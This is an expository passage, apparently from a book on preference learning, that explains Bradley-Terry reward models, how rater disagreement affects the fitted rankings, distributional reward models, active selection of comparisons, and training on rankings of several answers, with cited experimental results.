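Bradley-Terry training still returns scores when no scores can reproduce the population's choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the closest available model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which we used earlier to measure how much evidence a display set provides. The training loss equals a constant plus the average divergence between the true and fitted probabilities over the compared pairs. A pair that raters compare ten times as often therefore counts ten times as much in the average, and a pair that nobody compares doesn't count. If the Bradley-Terry formula is right and the network can represent the true scores, the smallest possible average is zero, and how often each pair is compared makes no difference in the long run. If the formula is wrong, improving the fit for one pair may worsen it for another, so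 the fitted scores depend on how often each pair is compared.

They tested this with two groups of simulated raters, one that followed the formula and one that departed from it. They chose the departures so that the closest Bradley-Terry model was the same for both groups. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the formula was right, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it was wrong. Stable scores are therefore not evidence that the model predicts people's choices well.

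### Margin and connectivity

Even when the formula is right, the learned order can be wrong because a developer has a limited number of comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that affect how often it is correct. One is the *margin* of a pair, which is the difference between the true scores of its two answers. If the network's estimate of the margin is off by less than the margin itself, the network still ranks the better answer first, so a pair with a larger margin can be ranked correctly despite a larger error.

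*Connectivity* measures how well the training comparisons can expose errors about the answers the network will later have to score. For any two scoring functions f and g that the network could learn, consider the ratio

(average squared disagreement between f and g about score differences in the training pairs) / (variance of f − g among the answers to be scored)

Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. Suppose raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. If each answer has its own score, f and g can agree about both training pairs even though g scores C and D ten points higher than f does. The ratio is then zero, and no number of further comparisons within the pairs will show which function is right. Comparing B with C would connect the two pairs. In a network, shared features can also connect them.

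The two properties combine in a bound that holds for any positive k:

share of pairs ordered correctly ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − (complexity term) / (k² × connectivity)

The complexity term depends on how flexible the network is, and it shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Pukdee and colleagues measured both properties on real data by training reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and testing them all on prompts from one of the four, UltraFeedback:

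| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but gives higher accuracy than the two safety datasets, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity with the test prompts. The evidence is suggestive, but it covers only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF gives slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF despite being worse on both margins and connectivity. Another reward model also supplied the correct answers for the test, so accuracy here measures agreement with that model and not directly with people.

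### Order and size of the scores

In 2024 Sun and colleagues argued that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. Their main case was *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model generates N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Any transformation that preserves the order, such as doubling or cubing every score, leaves the same answer on top. A developer who uses the scores only this way doesn't need accurate choice probabilities, so Bradley-Terry is one option among several.

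Their alternative ignores the pairing. It trains an ordinary classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, and uses the log-odds that an answer is preferred as its score. In effect, the classifier estimates how often an answer is preferred to the answers it is compared with. If those other answers are chosen at random, this frequency is the answer's Borda score. If they are mostly weak, the classifier will overrate the answer, whereas Bradley-Terry takes their scores into account.

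The experiments compared the methods in more than 12,000 setups, with six language models and two datasets of prompts. Each reward model was judged by how much answers improved when it picked the best of 500. The classifiers generally did better, and mislabelled comparisons harmed them less, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

The simulated raters in these experiments all shared one scoring model and made errors according to the logistic function, so the Bradley-Terry formula was correct. The classifiers' advantage must therefore have come from how the methods learn from limited, noisy data. The experiments provide no evidence about raters who want different things, and best-of-N sampling does not test whether a method gets score differences right.

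Differences matter when a developer uses the scores to train a language model. The usual objective rewards high scores but penalises departures from the original model. As Halpern and colleagues explain, its ideal solution is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(strength × score)

where the strength controls how far training may move the model. Suppose three answers are equally likely at first and the strength is 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 change their probabilities to 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 have the same order but give 37%, 33% and 30%. The developer could make up for this by raising the strength to 10, but no single strength can correct uneven errors. With scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, the second answer keeps 44%.

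The size of the differences between scores also affects how fast a language model learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines *reward variance* as the spread of scores among the answers that the language model is likely to give. Accuracy does not capture this spread because it depends only on the order of the scores. Pukdee and colleagues cite this and other work as evidence that language models learn more effectively from reward models with higher variance. Doubling all the scores quadruples the variance, so the scores must be normalised before comparing variance between reward models.

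The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, as it was for the lamps, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that it can shift separately for each prompt. Raters never compared answers to different prompts, but a developer relies on such comparisons when they release only answers that score above 2, or conclude from average scores that a model is better at law than at medicine.

### Raters who disagree

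Raters may differ because they want different things, not just because they make errors. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites the PRISM dataset, which covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, to challenge the standard practice of pooling all judgements into one score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not available to the network, such as the rater's identity or how they understood the instructions.

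Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. No Bradley-Terry scores give these figures, so the result depends on how often raters compare each pair:

| | Population | Fitted, all pairs equally often | Fitted, A and B ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | – | 0 | 0 |
| Score of B | – | 0.31 | −0.31 |
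| Score of C | – | −1.24 | −1.55 |
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% | 58% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% | 82% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% | 78% |

When raters compare every pair equally often, B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The fit is wrong by about 18 percentage points on every pair. If raters' preferences stay the same but they compare A with B ten times as often, A gets the highest score. The fit for that pair improves to within two or three points, but the errors on the other two pairs grow.

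The first result follows from a theorem that Siththaranjan and colleagues prove: if raters compare all pairs equally often and every answer has its own score, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda scores. At the best fit, raising or lowering an answer's score slightly must not change the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each answer i,

sum over the other answers j of logistic(score of i − score of j) = sum over the other answers j of P(i beats j)

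The fitted model thus predicts the right total number of wins for each answer, even if it predicts the wrong win share for every pair. For B, the predicted shares of 58% against A and 82% against C add up to 140%, as do the true shares of 40% and 100%.

Now add one half to both sides, as if each answer also met itself and won half the time. The left side becomes F(score of i), where

F(t) = sum over all answers j of logistic(t − score of j)

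F is the same function for every answer, and it always increases with t. The right side is i's total wins plus one half. An answer with more wins therefore has a higher score, and it also has a higher Borda score when every answer has the same number of opponents. In the example, the Borda scores are 0.7 for B, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. If one answer always wins, its score grows without limit unless the developer adds the usual small penalty on large scores. The theorem still holds with that penalty.

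*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the same equivalence for leaderboards of language models and points out that it can fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. In the example, A overtakes B once raters compare those two more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

A developer may influence these frequencies unintentionally, because a language model usually generates both answers in a pair, and the answers it generates most often are also the most frequent opponents. Halpern and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the random rival in the Borda score comes from the same model. In the example, every rater considers C worse than B, but the ranking then depends partly on how often the model generates C. A ranks first if C makes up less than a fifth of the generated answers, and B ranks first if C makes up more.

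Another common step, collecting several judgements of each pair and keeping only the majority's choice, has a similar effect. A then wins both of its comparisons, B wins one and C none, so A comes first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of majorities they win. The step removes the information that 40% of raters put A last, though developers often see it as a way to remove noise.

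The theorem assumes a separate score for every answer and, in effect, unlimited comparisons, so it holds only approximately for a real network. A network that gives similar answers similar scores can approach the Borda order if raters have judged enough similar pairs, but its features can also distort that order, as in the example about length.

### For and against the Borda order

Borda is easiest to justify when raters differ only through random variation. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a number to represent how much each rater values each answer, and compare Bradley-Terry's order with the order of the average values. If the variation around the average is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, the two orders agree under mild conditions. A developer who believes that raters share a standard and apply it imperfectly can then justify using the Borda order.

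The Borda score still has some merit when raters really disagree. In the 60/40 population, B is first or second for everyone, while A is last for 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is its average percentile across the raters' own rankings. The score therefore limits the influence of extreme values, which they consider an advantage if the people with the strongest feelings are the wrong ones to follow.

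But extreme values may also be the ones that matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for the majority but may leave poorer students without information they need to afford college.

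The 60/40 population shows why no fitting method can solve this problem from comparisons alone. Suppose A's supporters value A, B and C at 10, 3 and 2, and the other raters value them at 0, 3 and 2. The averages are then 6, 3 and 2, so A has the highest average value. If A's supporters instead value A at 4, its average drops to 2.4 and B has the highest. Every rater makes the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that sees only such comparisons will get the order of the average values wrong for some population.

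Halpern and colleagues bound how bad the result can be when raters value each answer between 0 and 1 and each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with a parameter η for how strongly choices respond to differences in value. In the worst case, when η is large, the best answer's average value is at least about η times the Borda winner's. When each rater contributes one anonymous comparison, no method can guarantee a factor below about η/2.

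*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this better guarantee. It looks for a way of answering that raters would prefer to any other at least half the time, rather than computing scores. In the 60/40 population this means always giving A, which wins a majority against both rivals. If the majorities form a cycle, it means choosing among several answers at random. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so Borda can still do better for a particular population, such as one with the second set of values above, where B is the better choice.

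Foley and Maskin's objection about strategic choices applies to raters too. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda score falls below 0.6 and A comes first.

Near copies of an answer can change the learned ranking even when every rater is honest. If the 60/40 raters compare three paraphrases of A, two of B and one version of C, all pairs equally often, A moves ahead of B. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closest to it, using a measure of closeness that the developer has to choose. Paraphrases then share a weight instead of each adding a new one.

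Later training can exaggerate the lead of whichever answer the reward model ranks first. With equal pair frequencies, B's reward is only 0.31 higher than A's. If the three answers start out equally likely, training with a strength of 1 gives B a probability of 51% and A 38%. With a strength of 5, B would get 82% and A, the favourite of 60% of the raters, would get 18%.

### Scores with a distribution

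A *distributional* reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. For the 60/40 population, it could give A a score of 9 with probability 60% and 1 with probability 40%, and always give B a 5 and C a 4. If it draws a score for each answer in a pair and picks the answer with the higher score, it reproduces all three percentages exactly, which no set of single scores can do. It also identifies A as the answer people disagree about.

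Siththaranjan and colleagues built two models of this kind. One learns probabilities for ten possible scores. The other learns a mean and a standard deviation for each answer and assumes a normal distribution, so that

P(i beats j) = Φ((mean of i − mean of j) / √(variance of i + variance of j))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. They tested both on comparisons in which raters had judged either how helpful or how harmless an answer was, without telling the network which. For the normal version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when it trained only on judgements of helpfulness, and 77% for harmlessness, but 53% for the mixture. The drop shows that the model detected a conflict that nobody had labelled. To make the conflict harder to infer from the prompts, the researchers had another language model relabel half the data by the opposite standard, so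 hidden context may be harder to detect in ordinary data.

They then used the models to judge 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer in 25% of pairs. The distributional models did so in 31% and 32% of pairs when the researchers compared answers by their average scores. Comparing answers by the bottom one percent of their distributions instead lowered the rates to 20% for the normal version and 13% for the ten-score version, while accuracy on helpfulness was about two points lower than the ordinary model's. The difference between 25% and 20% is nine pairs, so only the ten-score version made a convincing improvement.

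Judging answers by the bottom of the distribution makes sense when a low score means that someone considers an answer dangerous. For matters of taste, this method can penalize divisive answers more than Borda does. In the 60/40 population, it ranks A last, below an answer that everyone ranks below B.

The comparisons also do not fully determine the distribution. If A's ratings were 6 and 2 instead of 9 and 1, the three percentages would be the same, but A's average rating would fall from 5.8 to 4.4, below B's. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that assume a normal distribution, where comparisons alone do not determine the means and variances. It proposes also collecting coarse quality labels for some answers. If 60% of raters called A good and 40% called it bad, ratings of 9 and 1 would be more plausible than 6 and 2.

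*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses labels of good, normal and bad in a similar way, to anchor a model that learns a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. Without these labels, its 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, against 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model did better on the benchmark of human votes, with 68.3% against 63.9%. The two started from different language models, so the averages do not isolate the benefit of learning a distribution. Adding the quality labels changed the 32-billion-parameter model's average by less than a percentage point.

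A better test compares the learned distributions with several people's ratings of the same answer. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) does this and finds that its model's distributions have several peaks more often when raters disagree more strongly. This is more direct evidence that a model can learn where people disagree, but it doesn't show which answer a chatbot should give when they do.

Some developers keep the disagreeing groups apart. If they know who the raters are, they can train a reward model for each group. Otherwise, they can use a method described by Halpern and colleagues that fits several reward models whose combined choices match the population's. For the 60/40 raters, only one mixture of rankings fits: 60% rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The chatbot could then offer both A and B, or choose between them once it is clear what a user wants. With more answers,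 more than one mixture often fits, as in the example of the two populations with four lamps.

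## Collecting comparisons for a reward model

A developer can usually afford to have people judge only a small fraction of the available pairs of answers. Each judgement helps the network estimate the value of features that many answers share, so some pairs are more informative than others. The developer can try to pick the more informative pairs, and can also show raters more than two answers at a time.

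### The information in one comparison

Suppose the reward model gives each feature a weight, as in the earlier example about the South African president. The *Fisher information* of a comparison measures how much its result should narrow down the weights. For the Bradley-Terry formula, Liu and colleagues give it as

information = p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

where p is the probability that the first answer wins, d lists the differences between the two answers' features, and d dᵀ is the matrix of products of those differences. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.01 when one answer wins 99% of the time. An almost certain result therefore teaches about a twenty-fifth as much as an even one with the same feature differences. The best questions compare answers that differ a lot in their features but not too much in their overall appeal.

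To choose a whole batch, the developer can use *D-optimal design*, which means adding up the matrices and looking for the batch whose total has the largest determinant. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a larger determinant means a smaller confidence region for the weights. With two weights, the region is an ellipse whose area is proportional to 1/√determinant.

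In the earlier example, naming the right president had a weight of 1.5 and warning that the information may be out of date had a weight of 0.5. Four kinds of comparison are possible:

| Comparison | Feature differences | Better answer wins | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong president, neither with a warning | (1, 0) | 82% | 0.149 |
| Same president, with or without a warning | (0, 1) | 62% | 0.235 |
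| Right with a warning, or wrong without | (1, 1) | 88% | 0.105 |
| Right without a warning, or wrong with one | (1, −1) | 73% | 0.197 |

If the developer uses all 100 labels on the first comparison, the determinant is zero because the labels provide no information about warnings. Fifty labels on each of the first two comparisons give a determinant of 88. Fifty on each of the last two give 206, the highest for any division of the 100 labels, even though the third comparison has the most predictable result in the table. Each of the last two comparisons tests both features, so every label helps to estimate both weights. Switching from the first two comparisons to the last two reduces the standard error from 0.37 to 0.27 for the president's weight and from 0.29 to 0.27 for the warning's.

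The calculation uses the weights that the developer is trying to learn, so in practice the developer fits the model to the labels so far, uses the estimated weights to choose the next batch, and fits the model again. Some earlier designs avoided needing the weights by leaving out p(1 − p), but *Dual Active Learning* points out that this may make them suboptimal. For neural networks, *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies D-optimal design to the features that enter the last layer. Those features change when a developer trains the whole network, and Liu and colleagues caution that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are.

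The method in *Dual Active Learning* also chooses who should answer. If a rater's reliability β multiplies the score difference, as in the model of careless and hostile raters, the information from their answer includes a factor of β². For the last comparison in the table, a rater with a reliability of 0.5 provides 30% as much information as one with a reliability of 1. Asking the most reliable raters saves labels if everyone applies the same standard. But if someone's estimated reliability is low because their tastes differ, the developer will hear less from that person.

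### Asking where the model is unsure

Another approach is to train several networks on the same labels, then collect new labels for pairs on which their predictions differ. Suppose two networks both predict that the first answer in one pair will win 50% of the time, but for another pair, one predicts 90% and the other 10%. Only a label for the second pair can help show which network is better. A rule that selects pairs with the least predictable results would treat the two pairs as equally useful, because the average prediction is 50% for both.

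*Expected information gain* distinguishes the two pairs. It is the unpredictability of the networks' average prediction, measured in bits, minus the average unpredictability of their individual predictions. It is zero for the first pair and 0.53 bits for the second. The distinction matters when people disagree, because labels from an evenly split population stay unpredictable however many the developer buys.

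*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested this rule on 12 simulated control tasks, such as running, steering through a maze and twirling a pen with a robot hand. A simulated rater compared short stretches of movement, with a limit of 60 comparisons per method. The paper's own method, PreferenceEKF, estimates one network's parameters and the uncertainty about them, and updates both after each label. To keep the computation manageable, it works with 200 combinations of the parameters instead of every parameter separately.

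They scored each method by how well it predicted new preferences over the 60 questions. For a group of five networks, choosing questions by expected information gain raised the score by 0.12 compared with random questions. For PreferenceEKF, the gain was only 0.01, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). With questions chosen this way, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the group of networks. By these figures, switching from the group of networks to PreferenceEKF while keeping the questions random raised the score by about 0.16, more than choosing questions by expected information gain did for either method.

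The benefit of active selection also depended on the rule for choosing questions. When Zhou and Biyik chose the questions whose answers were least predictable, or those on which sampled networks disagreed most, PreferenceEKF did no better than with random questions. They also replaced the simulated rater with crowd workers. None of the methods predicted the workers' labels well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between the workers' preferences.

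### Pairs that are nearly tied

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design and similar methods pursue the wrong goal. These methods try to make the estimates precise, but a developer may only need to know which answer in each pair is better. In that case, a wide confidence interval for the score difference does no harm as long as it lies entirely on one side of zero. Consider three pairs:

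| Pair | Estimated score difference | Margin of error | Margin minus difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Y | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A rule that chooses the pair with the widest interval picks X, even though X's interval, from 0.5 to 3.5, excludes zero and so already shows which answer is better. A rule that chooses the pair with the most evenly matched answers picks Z. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule chooses the pair with the largest value in the last column, which is Y, because Y's interval has to shrink the most before it excludes zero.

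The greedy rule can save many labels. Suppose a model has 100 features and each question tests one of them. Ninety-nine features have a weight of 1, and the last has a weight of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method that picks the widest interval needs 100/0.1², or 10,000, labels because it divides them almost evenly among the questions. The greedy rule needs 100 + 1/0.1², or 200, because it soon settles the easy questions and uses the rest of its labels on the hard one.

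Zhao and Jun also have a slower algorithm with a stronger guarantee. It allocates labels to minimize the largest ratio of standard error to score difference, and it stops trying to settle pairs whose winners are already clear. Apart from constants and logarithms, the main term in its label count is within a factor of 1.2 of a lower bound if no answer wins more than 88% of the time. If some answers win 99.3% of the time, the factor rises to 19. The formula for the confidence intervals requires that the choice of questions not depend on the labels, so the algorithm has to repeat all its questions at the end and fit the model only to the new labels. In their experiments, Zhao and Jun used a practical version that keeps the original labels.

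An experiment tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. It took answer features from a two-billion-parameter language model, trained only the last layer, and chose comparisons to label in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the model predicted held-out preferences more accurately when the greedy rule chose the comparisons than when random selection or any of four other methods did. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while choosing the closest contests started slowly and almost caught up.

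They also used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models scored the chosen answers, and on average gave higher scores to those from the greedy rule than to those from any other method. But the advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some confidence intervals included zero.

A simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features shows why looking for near-ties is not enough. In 60 pairs, between 65% and 73% of raters preferred the better answer. In the other 40, only 51% or 52% did, and these pairs mostly tested the same combination of features. After about 10,000 labels, and again after 20,000, Zhao and Jun's slower algorithm had settled more pairs than any other method. Choosing near-ties did far worse than the other methods because it used most of its labels on that one combination and gathered little information about the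 rest.

These budgets allow at least a hundred labels per pair, as in a lamp study, whereas a reward-model dataset usually has one. Aiming to get every pair right also means treating a 51% majority as being as important as a 90% one. A developer may not want to use most of the budget to find out which of two almost equally popular answers more people prefer.

### Pairs with a clear winner

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of answers with a large gap in quality were more useful than pairs of similar quality. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they generated answers with 30 language models of different sizes. A selection rule then chose two of the answers, and another language model judged which was better by rating both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. The rules that used uncertainty relied on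 a group of small networks, which the researchers updated after each batch.

They used each resulting dataset in two ways. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and they trained a reward model from the same starting point. The table shows the improvement in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model:

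| How the rule chose the two answers | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that might be the best (Double Thompson Sampling) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| A strong answer and its strongest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| One probably good and one probably bad (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
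| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as meaningful if it is at least 0.8 points for the fine-tuned model or 2 points for the reward model. By that standard, the three established methods (InfoMax, Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB) did worse than random selection for fine-tuning, and none was clearly better than random selection for reward models. The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did better than random selection for both.

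A pair can be useful for fine-tuning even if its label carries almost no information. DeltaQwen, for example, always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and labels the larger model's answer as better without asking anyone. The model being fine-tuned learns from the contrast between the two answers. But a reward model trained on these pairs did much worse than one trained on random pairs, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the lack of variety in DeltaQwen's pairs. DeltaQwen also lost much of its advantage when they replaced direct preference optimisation with two other fine-tuning methods.

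The number of labels needed also depended on their use. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 pairs chosen at random or with the established methods. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match the score from the full original dataset. DRTS and DeltaUCB reduce labeling but not computing, because the developer still has to generate 30 answers to every prompt.

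These results do not directly contradict Zhao and Jun's. Zhao and Jun chose among ready-made pairs, mostly to predict which answer in each pair people prefer. Melikidze and colleagues chose two answers from a pool of very uneven quality and evaluated the models they trained. Comparing a good answer with a bad one tests many features at once, and judges seldom pick the wrong answer. If all the available answers come from one strong model, few pairs may differ greatly in quality.

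In that situation, active selection may gain little. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a rule that picks prompts on which the language model is uncertain, then filters pairs of answers by their predicted score difference. It finds that random selection with the same budget is hard to beat when a modern language model generates the answers during training. This may be because the model's own answers already provide varied and relevant comparisons.

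A developer should therefore use random selection as the baseline and test any other selection rule against it with the same number of labels. The test data should be a separate random sample of comparisons, because results on pairs that the rule selected can make a model look better or worse than it is. An active rule also changes how often raters compare each pair, which affects the fitted scores when raters disagree.

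### When a developer can use elimination

Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option. Melikidze and colleagues found that both algorithms identified strong answers in their experiments, but then compared them with other strong answers. Nested Elimination would have a similar problem. After dropping the weak answers to a prompt, it would collect no more comparisons that include them, but a reward model has to recognise weak answers to score them low.

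The stopping rule from a lamp study doesn't work for a reward model either. A lamp study ends when one lamp is far enough ahead, but a reward model has no single winner to find because each prompt has its own ranking. Developers therefore usually set a budget and try to train the best model they can with it.

Elimination does apply directly when the options are a few finished language models and a developer wants to choose one. For each vote, the developer draws a user and a prompt at random, shows the user an answer from every surviving model with the names hidden, and records the pick. The choice probability averages over prompts as well as people, so the prompts have to represent the work the chosen model will do. With four models, p = 0.8 and an error tolerance of 5%, Nested Elimination's threshold is 23 votes. The algorithm would take about 250 votes in the hardest population, by the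 earlier method of estimation. The winner may still be a poor choice for a particular kind of prompt, such as legal questions.

The developer can also use fewer labels by choosing the prompts. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) introduces Select-LLM, which looks for the queries that best distinguish the leading models. On 23 datasets, it needed between 14.9% and 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to identify the best model. On six of them, an alternative led at first, but only within the first 16% of the budget. These experiments measure how quickly a method finds the best model on a given dataset, and do not provide Nested Elimination's guarantee about a wider population.

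### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Raters often see more than two answers, even when the training method accepts only pairs. Tang and Feng describe two common ways to convert the data into pairs. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked people to rank several answers to each prompt and split each ranking into all possible pairs, so five ranked answers gave ten comparisons. Many academic studies instead have a reward model score several answers and keep only the best and the worst.

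As with Saha and Gopalan's rank breaking, the ten pairs from one ranking of five answers are not independent. If a rater ranks three equally good answers, each of the six possible rankings has a probability of one in six. A developer who treats the three pairs as independent gives each ranking a probability of only one in eight and assigns the remaining quarter to two cycles that no ranking can produce: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the reverse. This mistake makes the developer too confident in the fitted scores. Under the multinomial logit model, a ranking of five almost equally good answers carries about as much information as 5.4 separate comparisons, not ten.

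A complete ranking at least gives the right result for each pair, provided the rater's order stays the same when fewer answers are shown, but a single pick does not. In the 40/35/25 population, people who see all three options pick A 40% of the time, C 35% and B 25%. Suppose the developer records each pick as a win over the two options not chosen. A then appears to beat B in 40/65, or 62%, of their recorded contests and C in 53%, while C appears to beat B in 58%. All three results reverse the pairwise majorities, which put B first, C second and A last.

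A pick from three options is valid data, but only as a choice from those three. Converting it into pairs leaves the third option out of each pair and assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which this population violates. Keeping only the best and worst of five answers avoids counting the same judgement several times, but it discards what the rater said about the other three.

### Training on choices from larger sets

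Tang and Feng's method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, trains a language model on the original choices instead. Like direct preference optimisation, it gives each answer a score that depends on how much training has changed its probability:

score = constant × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

It then assumes a choice model and adjusts the language model to make the recorded choices more probable. With the multinomial logit model, the training loss for one pick is

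−log(exp(score of the pick) / sum of exp(score) over all displayed answers)

For two answers, this is the loss that direct preference optimisation uses. If the rater names the best two answers in order, the method adds a term of the same form for the second choice, with the first choice removed from the set.

The other version uses Feng and Tang's Mallows model, in which each displayed answer that ranks above the pick multiplies the pick's probability by the same factor, φ (the p of the ordinal attraction model). The loss is therefore −log φ times the number of displayed answers that score higher than the pick, plus a term that does not depend on the order. Tang and Feng train on a smooth version of this loss:

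−log φ × (sum over the other displayed answers of logistic(their score − score of the pick))

The factor −log φ gives more weight to prompts with more consistent preferences. When a rater names the best two of five answers, the loss has one term for scoring the first above the second and three terms for scoring the second above each of the remaining answers. The first term has four times the weight of each of the others.

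The two losses respond very differently to mistakes. Suppose the language model scores a rejected answer 4 points above the one the rater picked. The logit loss for a pair pushes to correct this about twice as strongly as when the scores are equal, while the Mallows loss pushes only a fourteenth as strongly. Training with the Mallows loss therefore depends mostly on pairs with close scores and is little affected by choices that strongly contradict the model's scores. This protects against mislabelled data but also makes serious errors slow to correct.

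Tang and Feng generated five answers to each of about 64,000 prompts with the model they wanted to train, and ranked them with a reward model. For training on pairs, they kept the top and bottom answers. They tested the trained models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, where a language model compared each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. They also used AlpacaEval 2, with its adjustment for answer length. Here are the results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3:

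| Training method | Training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | Top and bottom | 32.6% | 41.2% |
| Direct preference optimisation | All pairs implied by the top two | 29.6% | 33.0% |
| SimPO | Top and bottom | 33.5% | 44.2% |
| Logit | Best of five | 35.6% | 41.3% |
| Logit | Top two of five | 35.8% | 40.1% |
| Mallows | Top and bottom | 36.5% | 39.3% |
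| Mallows | Best of five | 36.3% | 39.2% |
| Mallows | Top two of five | 37.2% | 42.0% |

Splitting the choices into all their implied pairs gave the worst results in the table and took 11.5 hours of training, compared with 3.5 hours for the methods that used the choices directly. The Mallows version with the top two answers did best on Arena-Hard, 4.6 points above direct preference optimisation. But 3.9 of those points came from changing the choice model while keeping the same pairs. Using the top two of five added only 0.7, well within the margin of error of about two points on each figure. The larger set therefore seems to add little with the Mallows loss. It did more for the logit model, where moving from pairs to the best of five gained 3.0 points.

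Other results are less favourable to Tang and Feng's method. SimPO, which also uses the Bradley-Terry formula but adjusts its scores for answer length, beat every version of the method on the length-adjusted benchmark. With Mistral 7B as the starting model, SimPO also won on Arena-Hard, with 19.3% against 16.9% for the Mallows version with the top two. For Gemma 2 9B, the Mallows version was one point ahead of direct preference optimisation on Arena-Hard but more than two points behind on the length-adjusted benchmark.

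The results also depended on the judge. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge for Llama 3 on Arena-Hard, the Mallows version with the top two scored 25.8%, about the same as direct preference optimisation at 25.9%. The Mallows version trained on pairs scored 27.4% and SimPO 27.2%. The larger set no longer had an advantage, which removes most of this experiment's support for collecting richer choices.

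The experiment also did not compare showing people two answers with showing them five. A reward model did all the labelling, and it had to score all five answers even for the version trained on pairs, to identify the top and bottom ones. Its scores give a consistent ranking, whereas people can get tired of reading, pick carelessly and disagree with one another. The results show that the training loss matters when a consistent ranking is available, but not that asking people to choose from five answers is worth the effort.

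That effort is greater for AI answers than for lamps, because a rater has to read each one. Five answers take about two and a half times as long to read as two. If the answers are almost equally good and raters follow the multinomial logit model, picking the best of five gives only 1.6 times as much information as comparing two, so it isn't worth the extra reading. Naming the top two of five gives 3.1 times as much, which may be worth it if raters make the second choice quickly and carefully. Tang and Feng found no steady improvement from longer rankings. Naming the top three of five raised the Arena-Hard score by half a point over naming the top two, and naming the top four lowered it again.

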